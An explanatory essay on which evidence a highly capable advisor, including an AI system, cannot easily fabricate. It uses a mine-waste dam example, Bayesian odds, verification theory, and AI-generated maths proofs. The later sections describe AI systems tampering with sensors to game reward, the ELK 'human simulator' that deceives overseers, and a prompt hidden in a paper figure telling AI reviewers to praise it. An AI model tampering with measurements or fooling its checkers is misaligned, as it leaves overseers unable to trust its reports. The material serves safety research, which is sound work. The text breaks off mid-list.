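# Evidence that a highly capable advisor cannot easily fabricate

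## What makes evidence hard to fabricate

People who make large decisions mostly rely on others who know more than they do. A cabinet cannot redo the work of its intelligence service, and a company's board sees the business largely through accounts its managers prepare. Economists, lawyers, auditors and engineers have all worked on what an advisor could show that would be very hard to show if the advice were false. Such evidence is hard to fabricate because producing it for a false claim takes money the advisor would not spend, or control the advisor does not have. A convincing argument is no substitute, and AI has made this problem pressing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters while listeners could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

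### A minister asks about a dam

Suppose a minister is responsible for a dam that holds back mine waste above a town. An AI system collects the sensor readings, schedules repairs and writes the weekly summary. This week it reports that the dam is safe. The minister, who is not an engineer, asks what evidence could show that the dam is safe.

The *advisor*, here the AI system, is the person or machine whose claims the *decision-maker* relies on, and it may gain from misleading her. She has to act on the advice and knows less than its source. The *ground truth* is the actual state of affairs, here whether the dam will hold, as opposed to any report of it. Economists call the bare sentence "the dam is safe" cheap talk, because the advisor gives up nothing by saying it and nobody can check it as it stands.

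A *measurement chain* connects the dam to the minister. Water presses on a sensor, the sensor sends a signal down a cable, a computer stores the number, a program averages it with others, a screen displays the result, and somebody reads the screen. To *fabricate* evidence means to produce evidence for a false claim. The advisor can do that by forging a record anywhere along the chain or by altering what the chain measures, for instance by draining the ground around the one gauge the minister checks.

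She needs an *anchor*, an observation tied to ground truth that the advisor cannot easily produce or alter. It must also reach her through an *independent channel*, a route that passes through nothing the advisor controls. A surveyor she picks and pays herself might be such a channel, but a second screen in the same control room is not.

The advisor may not be lying, but the minister cannot tell, and an honest failure in the chain would look the same to her. A similar failure happened in Missouri on 14 December 2005, when the operators of the Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant pumped a mountaintop reservoir over its walls and the embankment gave way. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006) reports an investigation of the causes, carried out for the federal energy regulator. The water level came from pressure sensors hanging inside a plastic pipe, which the owner had not bolted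 to the concrete because bolts would have pierced a new liner. The pipe shifted, apparently under the force of the pumped water, and dragged the sensors upward. A sensor nearer the surface has less water above it, so the displayed level fell below the real one. When the last pump stopped, the display read 1,593.7 feet, but water was already running over the lowest part of the wall, at 1,597 feet.

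The control system averaged three of these sensors, and later two, but this did not help because they hung in the same pipe and rose together. A separate gauge in the power plant had read 4.2 feet higher than the reservoir sensors the day before. It was less precise, and operators did not use it for water level while the pumps ran, but it had no connection with the loose pipe. Eleven weeks earlier, two employees at the reservoir had climbed onto the roof of their vehicle and seen the water within four inches of the top of the wall. They corrected the display by 0.4 feet. Staff later also lowered the automatic shut-off by two feet, which was still too little.

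### Authentic, relevant, selected

A person who asks whether evidence is "real" may be asking whether it is authentic (it comes from where it appears to come from), whether it is relevant (it would look different if the claim were false), or whether somebody selected it from a larger stock to mislead. Evidence can pass one of these tests and fail another badly.

In January 2019, a mine-waste dam at Brumadinho in Brazil that had been certified as stable collapsed and killed 270 people. The American securities regulator, the SEC (2022), accused the owner, Vale, of manipulating safety audits and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates over several years. Vale settled for about $56 million without admitting or denying the charges, according to Claims Journal's *Brazilian Miner Vale to Pay $56 Million* (2023). If the regulator was right, the problem lay in the certificates' contents and how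 Vale obtained them, so checking that the signatures were genuine would not have exposed it.

The backup alarm at the Taum Sauk reservoir provided authentic evidence that was not relevant to safety, a failure that is easy to overlook. The alarm was a pair of probes that would stop the pumps once water touched both, and it stayed silent on the morning of the breach. Hendron and colleagues found the upper probe set higher than the lowest stretch of wall, so water could spill over before reaching it. St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007) reported that employees of the owner had told police investigators the probes were raised so high that the water never touched them. An alarm in that position is silent whether the reservoir is safe or overflowing, so an operator cannot use its silence to tell which is true.

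Selection is harder to notice, because every item may be authentic and relevant. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a computer model of it, based on the tobacco industry's long campaign to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. Simulated scientists test a new option that works slightly more often than an old one, which works half the time. Simulated policy makers start out sceptical of the new option and revise their beliefs using results from the scientists they listen to and from a propagandist. The propagandist forwards only real results that favour the old option, which keep turning up by chance. Under many settings of the model, the scientists became more than 99% confident that the new option was better, while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was not.

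The effect weakened when policy makers listened directly to more of the scientists. It also depends on the policy makers being naive: they treat the forwarded results as an ordinary sample, and may count the same result twice if it reaches them from both a scientist and the propagandist. Someone who knew the propagandist's habits would discount the forwarded results more heavily, but only a person who suspects there is a propagandist can do this.

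### The odds formula

Authenticity, relevance and selection all bear on a single ratio. Let *t* be the chance that the minister would see a given piece of evidence if the dam were safe. Let *f* be the chance that she would see the same evidence if the dam were not safe, with every way of faking it included. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives:

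posterior odds = prior odds × *t*/*f*

The prior odds are the odds she would have given before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the ones she should give afterwards.

Suppose she starts at even odds and *t* is 0.9. If an unsafe dam would yield the same evidence only one time in a hundred, *f* is 0.01, the odds that the dam is safe rise to 90 to 1, and she can be about 99% sure. If the advisor could have shown her the same evidence half the time even if the dam were unsafe, *f* is 0.5, the odds rise only to 1.8 to 1, and she can be about 64% sure, though the document she reads may be identical in both cases.

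So *f* matters more than *t* here. Raising *t* from 0.9 to 1 would lift that 64% only to 67%. Because *f* covers both honest error and deceit, a more precise instrument may barely lower it. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the advisor would rewrite a bad reading. Then a gauge that misreads once in a million provides practically the same evidence as one that misreads once in a thousand, because *f* is about 0.1 for both.

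Even a modest chance of a lie can make a report much weaker evidence. Giulio D'Agostini's *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, has a toy problem in which someone draws a ball from one of two boxes. Seeing a white ball multiplies the odds that it came from one of the boxes by about 13. If a witness reports the colour instead, and lies whenever a die lands on six, his report of a white ball multiplies the odds by less than 4.

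The formula also accounts for selection, provided the minister treats her evidence as the advisor showing her a normal reading, rather than as a gauge reading normal. Suppose a dam has twenty gauges, and each reads normal 95% of the time if the dam is safe and 60% of the time if it is failing, independently of the others (the numbers are invented). If she picks a gauge at random and it reads normal, *t*/*f* is about 1.6, so she has learned a little. If the advisor picks, it can find a normal gauge on practically any failing dam, so the ratio falls to about 1 and she learns almost nothing, even though the gauge works and the reading is true.

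Nobody can give the minister an exact value for *f*, and if the advisor is much cleverer than she is, her estimate will probably be too low. The formula is still useful because it leads her to ask what it would have taken to show her the same thing if the dam were failing.

### Why a second source can be worth almost nothing

Asking for more evidence helps less when the same controller is behind all of it. Suppose the minister has two channels, each with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, and both indicate that the dam is safe. Each one alone multiplies the odds by 9. If they are independent, together they multiply the odds by 81, which takes her from 50% to nearly 99%. If one controller is behind both, the second will agree with the first whatever the state of the dam, so it adds nothing and she stays at the 90% she reached with the first.

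Partial overlap also removes much of the benefit of a second channel. If half of each channel's 0.1 comes from the same weakness, such as a shared password or contractor, the pair multiplies the odds by only about 15.

Adding more sources does not solve the minister's problem either. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) considers a police line-up in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect about 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. It also assumes a 1% chance that the police have run the line-up so badly that every witness picks the suspect with 90% probability, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses brings the probability of guilt to 95%, and beyond a certain point each further witness lowers it. Witnesses who identify a guilty suspect only about half the time are unlikely to agree ten times in a row,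 so when they do, a badly run line-up becomes the better explanation. The minister should be just as suspicious when every light in her control room is green if one piece of software controls them all.

Evidence is also harder to fabricate when it comes from many independent sources. *A defense of Columbo* compares one very strong item of evidence with ten weaker, independent items that nominally add up to the same strength, and the suspicion that somebody might be lying weakens the ten much less. In *What Info Is Verifiable?*, the economist Robin Hanson tentatively suggests that people treat a fact as verifiable when they can ask many different sources and reliably get the same answer, and that this agreement is worth something when the sources find it too hard to coordinate on anything except the truth. He notes that a totalitarian regime can also get everyone to agree.

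The evidence so far suggests that a second AI system offers only a partly independent opinion, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes, and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since an outcome that nobody could foresee makes all forecasters, including humans, wrong in the same direction. But that doesn't explain the results of *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), in which models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Copies of one model are even less independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in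 LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten of them have the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. The models in these comparisons were making honest mistakes, so a second opinion would be worth even less to the minister if the advisor could influence the system giving it.

The Brumadinho dam collapse suggests what a properly separate channel might have added. The dam had passed stability tests only months before, and its own instruments reportedly gave no warning. Grebby, Sowter and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced analysis of satellite data reveals ground deformation precursors*, later analysed free radar images from the European Sentinel-1 satellites, which neither the mine's owner nor its auditors controlled. They found movement that sped up in the last months, and they calculate that routine analysis would have given a warning 44 days before the collapse. However,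 they already knew where and when to look. Earlier satellite studies of the dam had found movement that seemed consistent with ordinary settling, and a conventional processing method yielded usable measurements over only 3.3% of the structure. The owner could not alter the images, but a minister would still have needed someone competent and independent to interpret them.

### Five kinds of evidence

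Several kinds of evidence are reputed to be hard to fabricate, and they differ in what a faker would need to have or control. To fake a physical experiment or measurement, the faker needs control over some step in the measurement process or over the object being measured. Making a forecast that events later prove right requires foresight or power over the outcome, unless the faker can bend the rule for judging forecasts or quietly drop the ones that failed.

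To fake what someone observes directly, such as by climbing onto a truck to look over a wall, a faker has to stage the scene and know beforehand where the observer will look. Cryptographic records use mathematics to establish who signed a document, or that it existed by a certain date. To forge one, the faker has to steal a secret key or break the scheme, though a person can still sign a falsehood. If evidence has to survive an opponent, as in a court, the faker has to outwit, bribe or silence somebody who gains by exposing the fake.

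People disagree about how far any of this protects the minister. Optimists think checking an answer stays easier than producing one, so a person of ordinary ability can hold a far better informed advisor to the truth. Others reply that a sufficiently capable system can corrupt the instruments, and therefore every reading the minister would use to check it. Still others think both sides focus on cases like dams, while the largest decisions a leader faces can't be checked against anything until it is too late.

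## The view that checking an answer stays easier than producing it

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI researcher Jan Leike (2023) argues that evaluating is easier than generating in a great many fields. He points out that people who could never build a smartphone can still tell which of two phones suits them better, and that spectators can see who is winning a match they could not play in. If he is right, the minister with the mine-waste dam needs only enough ability, or enough help, to check what her advisor tells her.

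### The case from experience

Leike expects AI systems to take on harder and harder tasks, while people's ability to reliably evaluate the work without help fails to keep up. He proposes using AI for part of the checking. Suppose a model has written a large program. A human reviewer will probably miss some of the bugs, but if a second model points to a line and gives an input that makes the program fail, the reviewer can easily confirm that bug.

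Testing whether such help works is hard because people need it most on tasks where nobody knows the right answer. Leike proposes planting flaws, an idea he credits to a colleague. Researchers take a real answer, make a second version with a subtle mistake, and show each reviewer one version at random. They then count how often reviewers find the mistake with and without an AI assistant. In an early experiment on text summaries, people who saw a model's critiques found more flaws, though Leike called the effect subtle. He also left open the large problem that an assistant for tasks people can't evaluate is itself hard to evaluate, and might learn to recognise when nobody can check its work.

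Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, has defended a similar position in online exchanges with critics. He pointed out that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. They don't catch every fraud, but Christiano thinks a meaningful chance of catching each one is enough for people to hand work over to AI.

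Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, is more specific about when checking is easy. He lists five conditions:

- everyone agrees on what a good answer is;
- checking one answer takes seconds;
- a checker can test many answers at the same time;
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the answer;
- the checker can rank answers by quality, instead of only passing or failing them.

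A sudoku meets the first four criteria. A new diet meets hardly any of them. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether that does people any good would take years. Some tasks fall in between. For example, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them.

Wei's main claim is that developers can most easily train AI on tasks that meet these conditions, so AI will solve those tasks first. This helps a decision-maker whose questions resemble a sudoku. But the question of whether a dam will hold for thirty years is more like the diet example, and the people who trained her advisor could judge its answers to such questions only loosely.

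### Answers that carry their own proof

None of this shows that checking stays easier when the advisor is vastly more able than the checker, but computer science does show it for some questions. The simplest cases involve a *certificate*, extra information that lets someone confirm an answer without repeating the search for it. If an advisor claims that 8,051 is not a prime number and offers 83 and 97 as its factors, the checker can confirm the claim by multiplying them. For a suitably chosen number of many hundreds of digits, no publicly known method can find the factors in a reasonable time, yet any laptop can multiply them in an instant. The checker doesn't need to trust the advisor, because false factors give the wrong product.

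Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, notes that the security of the internet depends on some answers being easier to check than to produce. He gives differential equations as another example, since a student who does not know why a solution technique works can still check the solution by substituting it into the equation.

A yes-or-no question is in the class *NP* if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows only moderately with the length of the question. The class *P* contains the questions a computer can answer in polynomial time without being given a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find, but nobody has proved this.

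If a problem is in NP, every "yes" answer has a short proof that is easy to check, but a "no" answer may not. Someone who claims that a route can visit every town on a map exactly once only has to show the route. If the claim is that no such route exists, nobody knows of a kind of short, easily checked proof that would always work. "The dam is safe" has the same form as the second claim, because it means that there is no likely way for the dam to fail.

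### Asking questions the advisor cannot predict

A checker who can put questions to the advisor can confirm even some claims that have no known certificate. Suppose the advisor says that two large networks of dots and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for the minister to check this, although she can't tell the networks apart herself:

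1. She flips a coin in secret to choose one of the two networks.
2. She shuffles the labels on its dots at random and shows the advisor the result.
3. The advisor has to name the network she started from.
4. She repeats this with a new coin flip and a new shuffle each time.

If the networks differ, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and a sufficiently able advisor will answer correctly every time. If they are the same, the copy is equally likely to have come from either, so it doesn't reveal how the coin fell. Even an advisor with unlimited ability can then only guess, so a liar has a 1/2 chance of surviving each round and a 1/2²⁰ chance, or 1 in 1,048,576, of surviving 20. A host who can't taste the difference between two wines could use the same method to test a guest who claims to, by flipping a coin to choose which wine to pour.

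The coin flip is a *random challenge*, a test that the checker chooses unpredictably after the advisor has committed to a claim. In the odds formula, *t* is 1 and *f* is about one in a million, so the minister's odds go from even to about a million to one. But if the advisor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing the coin, *f* is about 0.001, and extra rounds barely lower it.

Random challenges also reduce the work of checking ordinary calculations. Engineering software often multiplies matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each takes a billion multiplications by the usual method. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a much faster way to check the result. To test an advisor's claim that *A* times *B* equals *C*, the checker picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones, multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A*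 by the result, and compares this with *C* times *r*. For matrices of this size, the check takes about three million multiplications.

A small example shows how the check catches an error. Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the advisor gives the last entry as 51. With *r* = (0, 1), *B* times *r* is (6, 8), and multiplying that by *A* gives (22, 50). Multiplying the advisor's table by *r* gives (22, 51) instead, so the checker catches the error. With *r* = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), so the checker misses the error.

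A wrong product passes the check with probability at most 1/2. Each wrong entry in *C* is multiplied by one digit of *r*, and whatever the other digits are, at most one of that digit's two possible values can make the errors in the row cancel out. Using 20 independent columns brings the probability that a wrong product passes below one in a million. The columns have to be unpredictable, because an advisor that knew them in advance could put its error wherever they all have a zero.

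In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that a checker with modest computing power can use random questions to verify any answer that a computer could find with a moderate amount of memory, however long the search took. The check works however capable the advisor is. But someone must first state the question exactly in mathematics, and for a question like "will the dam hold?" that requires measuring the dam.

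### Is it hard to find a misleading argument?

Persuasive answers may be hard to find and easy to check, just as honest ones can be. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard*, imagines a persuader who has a stock of true facts and chooses which to disclose to a listener, who revises her beliefs by the rules of probability. According to the paper's theorem, deciding whether any selection would raise her belief in a claim above a given level, such as 95%, is NP-complete. This means that solutions are quick to check and that the problem is at least as hard as any other in NP. The persuader can't simply judge the facts one at a time, because each new fact can change what the others mean, and thirty facts allow more than a billion selections.

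The printed proof has a gap. In its test case, disclosing every fact works whenever any selection of facts does, so the persuader has nothing to search for. The theorem looks repairable using a test case where each disclosure also loses the persuader some belief.

Even if the proof is sound, the result would give the minister little comfort. It describes the worst case, and Wojtowicz points out that cherry-picking is sometimes easy. A persuader who wants the average of a set of independent measurements to look high can disclose just the high ones, much as the propagandist did in the tobacco model described earlier. The quick check also tests whether a selection of facts persuades, not whether the claim is true. The difficulty of finding a persuasive selection protects listeners against persuaders who are bad at searching, and a more capable advisor would presumably be better at it.

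### Wentworth's objections

John Wentworth, another AI researcher, thinks the argument from NP is close to circular, because NP by definition contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. His counterexample from outside NP is the task of writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. The task is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and ends is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly determine for every program whether it halts, so checking an answer to this task is, in general, impossible.

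Christiano replied that a customer doesn't have to accept every program she is offered. If she asks for a pile of sand more than six inches high and gets one that is barely higher, she can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler. Likewise, she can insist on a program that obviously halts and reject anything obscure. The advisor then has to produce an answer she can check, and one she can't check counts as no answer.

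Wentworth objected that this works only if the supplier isn't trying to fool the customer. An adversary would look for a program that seems obviously fine but isn't, so it would search for weaknesses in the customer's judgement as well as in her tests. She would also have to check the whole program to find a flaw hidden in one place. Christiano agreed that hidden flaws are hard to find, but thought that AI systems could find them and that they would then be easy to confirm. After looking at entries in a contest for malicious code that appears innocent, he judged that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

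The two also disagreed about the lack of counterexamples. Wentworth said people would mostly miss flaws that are too subtle to confirm, so seeing few of them is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano answered that researchers could look for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and that in software anyone can settle the argument by carrying out the attack.

Christiano seems right about individual flaws. A working attack proves that a program is insecure, and a crack proves that something is wrong with a dam. But as another participant objected, a reviewer can fix every problem an assistant reports and still not know whether any remain. If the assistant reports nothing, the minister is in the same position as the Taum Sauk operators, whose alarm was silent, unless she has some reason to think the assistant would have reported a problem. Setting AI systems to argue against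 each other, a method that belongs with courts and opposed experts, is one proposed way to give her that reason.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) says he thinks most things in his house, such as his chair and keyboard, are worse than they need to be in ways he didn't notice when he bought them. Manufacturers have little incentive to fix what buyers overlook. He expects that when people delegate research to AI, the work will likewise do well on everything they know how to check but may fail on something else that matters.

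Several commenters objected that this is an argument against a different claim, because checking can be hard and still be easier than producing. Someone who can't spot every fault in a chair may still find it far easier to choose a good one than to make one. Some also doubted that Christiano holds the view Wentworth describes, and Christiano did not reply.

The distinction is fair, but it doesn't solve the minister's problem. For a chair, "easier" is good enough, since a hidden fault only gives the buyer a sore neck. Wentworth replied that one essential property that is hard to check is enough to block delegation, however many others are easy to check. For a dam, the strength of the ground beneath it could be such a property. Another commenter added that computing power is often irrelevant. For example, nobody can write down a test that identifies the best fridge for a given person, so no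 amount of calculation will check the choice. Some of the largest decisions have the same problem because there is no answer to check.

### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematics should be one of the best cases for the view that checking stays easier than producing, because others are supposed to be able to check a proof. Yet OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged in February that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. On 6 October the company gave experts much more to review when it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro,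 the company's premium service.

About 42% of the main results came with a formalised proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). These proofs were written in Lean, a programming language that makes every step explicit enough for a small program, called the kernel, to check. Readers had to follow the other arguments themselves, and OpenAI warned that some of those might contain errors.

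OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems*, reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen more. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts for the withdrawals.

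Human readers made slow progress. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts in his field, judged seven relevant and found only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The mathematician Melissa Lee described a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on a favourite problem and could not understand it. She asked an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the headline results, and its reply described the result as a serious hallucination, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). The model may itself have been wrong, so its reply did not help her decide whether the result was correct.

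For the unformalised proofs, checking now takes longer than producing, the reverse of the usual pattern. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model took about three hours to produce a result, whereas mathematicians typically need months or even years to review a major one.

Formalisation again makes an answer easier to check than to produce. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to the company, as reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, its model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Most of the advisor's extra work is writing a proof that a machine can check, and other people can then run the check themselves.

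People still have to read some of a Lean file themselves. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that the kernel confirms only that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. A file may add its own assumptions or leave a gap marked by the placeholder "sorry", though a reader who knows what to look for can detect these. The reader also has to decide whether the formal statement matches the conjecture in the title. This is usually much less work than following the proof, but Lean does not flag a mismatch, and only someone who understands the conjecture can see it.

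### When the answer key is wrong

Wei also suggests making checking easier by doing the hard work in advance. A teacher with an answer key can mark a difficult exam in minutes, and a programmer with a good set of tests can check code without reading it. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, separates problems that contain their own test from those that people can check only with privileged information, such as an answer key. The difference matters because a stranger can verify the factors of a number or a formal proof directly, while the reliability of a key depends on the people who wrote it.

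Recent answer keys have contained many mistakes. In June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI issued a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. Earlier that year, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks. It reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit covered only suspicious tasks, so the rate for the whole set may well be lower.

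A reference list can mislead in the other direction too. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the manager had relied on a website that listed the problems as "open". Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed.

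Answer keys also become less useful as the advisor improves. Suppose, for illustration, that a key is wrong on 5% of questions and the advisor on 1%, independently. When the two disagree, the key is wrong about five times in six. A decision-maker who marks the advisor down for every disagreement will mostly be penalizing correct answers, and if she overrides the key whenever the advisor objects, the key no longer serves as a check on the advisor. She needs another way to settle the disputed cases, such as a certificate or an experiment.

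### The cost of checking

Checking an answer can be easier than producing it and still become the bottleneck. In the economic model that Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) present in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. People first adopted AI widely for uses such as chat and images, which a user can judge in seconds. As systems take on longer tasks, a growing share of the work becomes cheap to produce but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues call this region the "runaway risk zone".

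A firm in that zone has a reason to use unchecked work anyway, because it keeps the savings while other people bear much of the harm if the work is wrong. The supply of checkers may also shrink. Experts learn their trade partly by doing routine work, so if AI takes over the junior jobs, fewer people will acquire the judgement that checking needs. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* cites early evidence from other research that employment among younger workers in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen by around 16%. That fall fits the prediction but doesn't establish it, since a drop in hiring today is a weak guide to how many competent checkers there will be in twenty years.

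The cost of producing answers has collapsed in some areas. OpenAI put the total cost of finding solutions to ten open mathematical problems at roughly $2,000, in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. But the same model then formalised the results, which fits poorly with a theory that ties the cost of verification to human time. Where a proof checker exists, the expensive part of verification can get cheaper too.

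Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that this will spread well beyond mathematics. He imagines documents arriving with a checklist showing that Claude, Gemini and GPT have each confirmed that the facts are accurate and the logic is consistent. Catalini and colleagues think that using AI to verify AI produces false confidence, because the systems share blind spots. The correlated errors described in the previous section support their view. A language model judging a document is also much easier to manipulate than a proof checker. Retraction Watch reported on a published paper with an instruction hidden in one of its figures, in tiny type the same colour as the graph, telling AI reviewers to give it a good review.

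The minister can still shift some of the work of checking onto her advisor. She can refuse claims that lack a certificate wherever one is possible, and ask for the stability calculation in a form that an independent program can check. The program would catch an arithmetic error or a missing step, but not false values for the water pressure and soil strength, which come from instruments.

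## The view that a capable system can corrupt the instruments

The minister knows the water pressure inside her dam only as a number at the end of a measurement chain, and so does any engineer she asks for help. Every check on the physical world ends in a reading, so an advisor that can alter all the readings will pass every check. Someone can therefore agree that checking an answer is easier than producing it and still think the advisor could deceive the minister.

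### Why tampering can be the best plan

The advisor could corrupt the gauges without intending to deceive her. Suppose its builders designed it to choose the plan most likely to keep the gauge readings normal next month. Strengthening the embankment gives a 95% chance of normal readings, while draining the ground around the gauges gives 99% (the numbers are invented). The advisor will choose the drains, because it ranks plans only by predicted readings and ignores the strength of the dam. The more plans it can consider, the more likely it is to find one that scores higher than a real repair.

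*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives two conditions for a system to have an incentive to corrupt its instruments. The system must be able to corrupt them, and doing so must increase the reward it observes. A weak advisor often fails the first condition because it can't find a way to influence the instruments. People who hold this view expect that protection to disappear as systems become more capable, so they consider an instrument's good record with today's advisors a poor guide to its reliability with later ones.

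The same reasoning applies to *f*, the chance that the minister would see a normal reading from an unsafe dam. For an ordinary fault, such as the loose pipe at Taum Sauk, engineers can estimate *f* from experience with similar equipment. If the advisor is searching for ways to produce normal readings, *f* depends on how well the advisor searches. It approaches 1 for a sufficiently able advisor, so a normal reading gives the minister almost no evidence that the dam is safe.

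### The vault, the diamond and the camera

Paul Christiano, who defended easy checking against Wentworth, also helped to write the best-known statement of this problem. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't understand the machinery. The system works like this:

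1. A *predictor* takes the current camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage it expects to follow.
2. People look at predicted footage and judge whether the diamond seems safe.
3. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. The one the system picks may stop a thief, or it may swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture. The footage looks equally good in all three cases.

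However, the predictor could hardly forecast the footage from a tampered camera unless its calculations somehow accounted for the tampering. The system therefore contains the information the owner needs, which Christiano and colleagues call *latent knowledge*, and the problem is getting it out. The natural approach is to add a second part, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on situations they fully understand and hope that it also answers honestly in situations they don't.

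But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after watching the footage.

| What happens in the vault | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
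| A thief takes it and tampers clumsily with the camera | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief takes it and tampers so well that nobody can tell | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

The training examples can come only from the first three rows, because nobody could label the fourth correctly. The two reporters get identical scores on those rows, so the scores don't favour the honest one. If a person mislabels an example, the human simulator even scores higher than the direct translator, because it copies the mistake.

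Christiano and colleagues looked for better training examples by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" looks for a case where it fails. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the footage herself, since she knows what she did. That would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates an ideal viewer who checks for every trick a human could think of. The builder then suggested using AI assistants to teach people more science so that they could label harder cases. But the vault system might still exploit a physical effect that even these people didn't understand. A reporter can score perfectly by imitating the judgement of whoever supplies the labels.

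Under this deliberately strict test, a method failed if the breaker could describe one plausible world in which it broke, even an unlikely one. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that real training would produce a human simulator, but they did not claim that it would. They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022.

### Trying to detect tampering

ARC's next idea, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the report, was to ask why the diamond appears on camera. Normally, it appears because light keeps bouncing off the same stable object. If a thief swaps in a perfect fake between two frames, the camera shows the same picture for a different reason. A detector that recognized how the predictor normally arrives at "diamond on camera" could raise an alarm when it got there another way. To build one, researchers would need a precise definition of an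 explanation and a practical way to find explanations inside a large model. ARC had neither, and thought there was a good chance that nobody would find a practical method.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the problem into an experiment. They built four sets of examples, each with several measurements of some outcome:

- **Diamond in a vault:** short programs add and remove objects from a list that starts with a diamond in it. The measurements are the list's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed description, and a program can fake all three.
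- **Generated stories:** GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system with a profit target. The measurements are what an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transaction records. In some stories the system forges the evidence.
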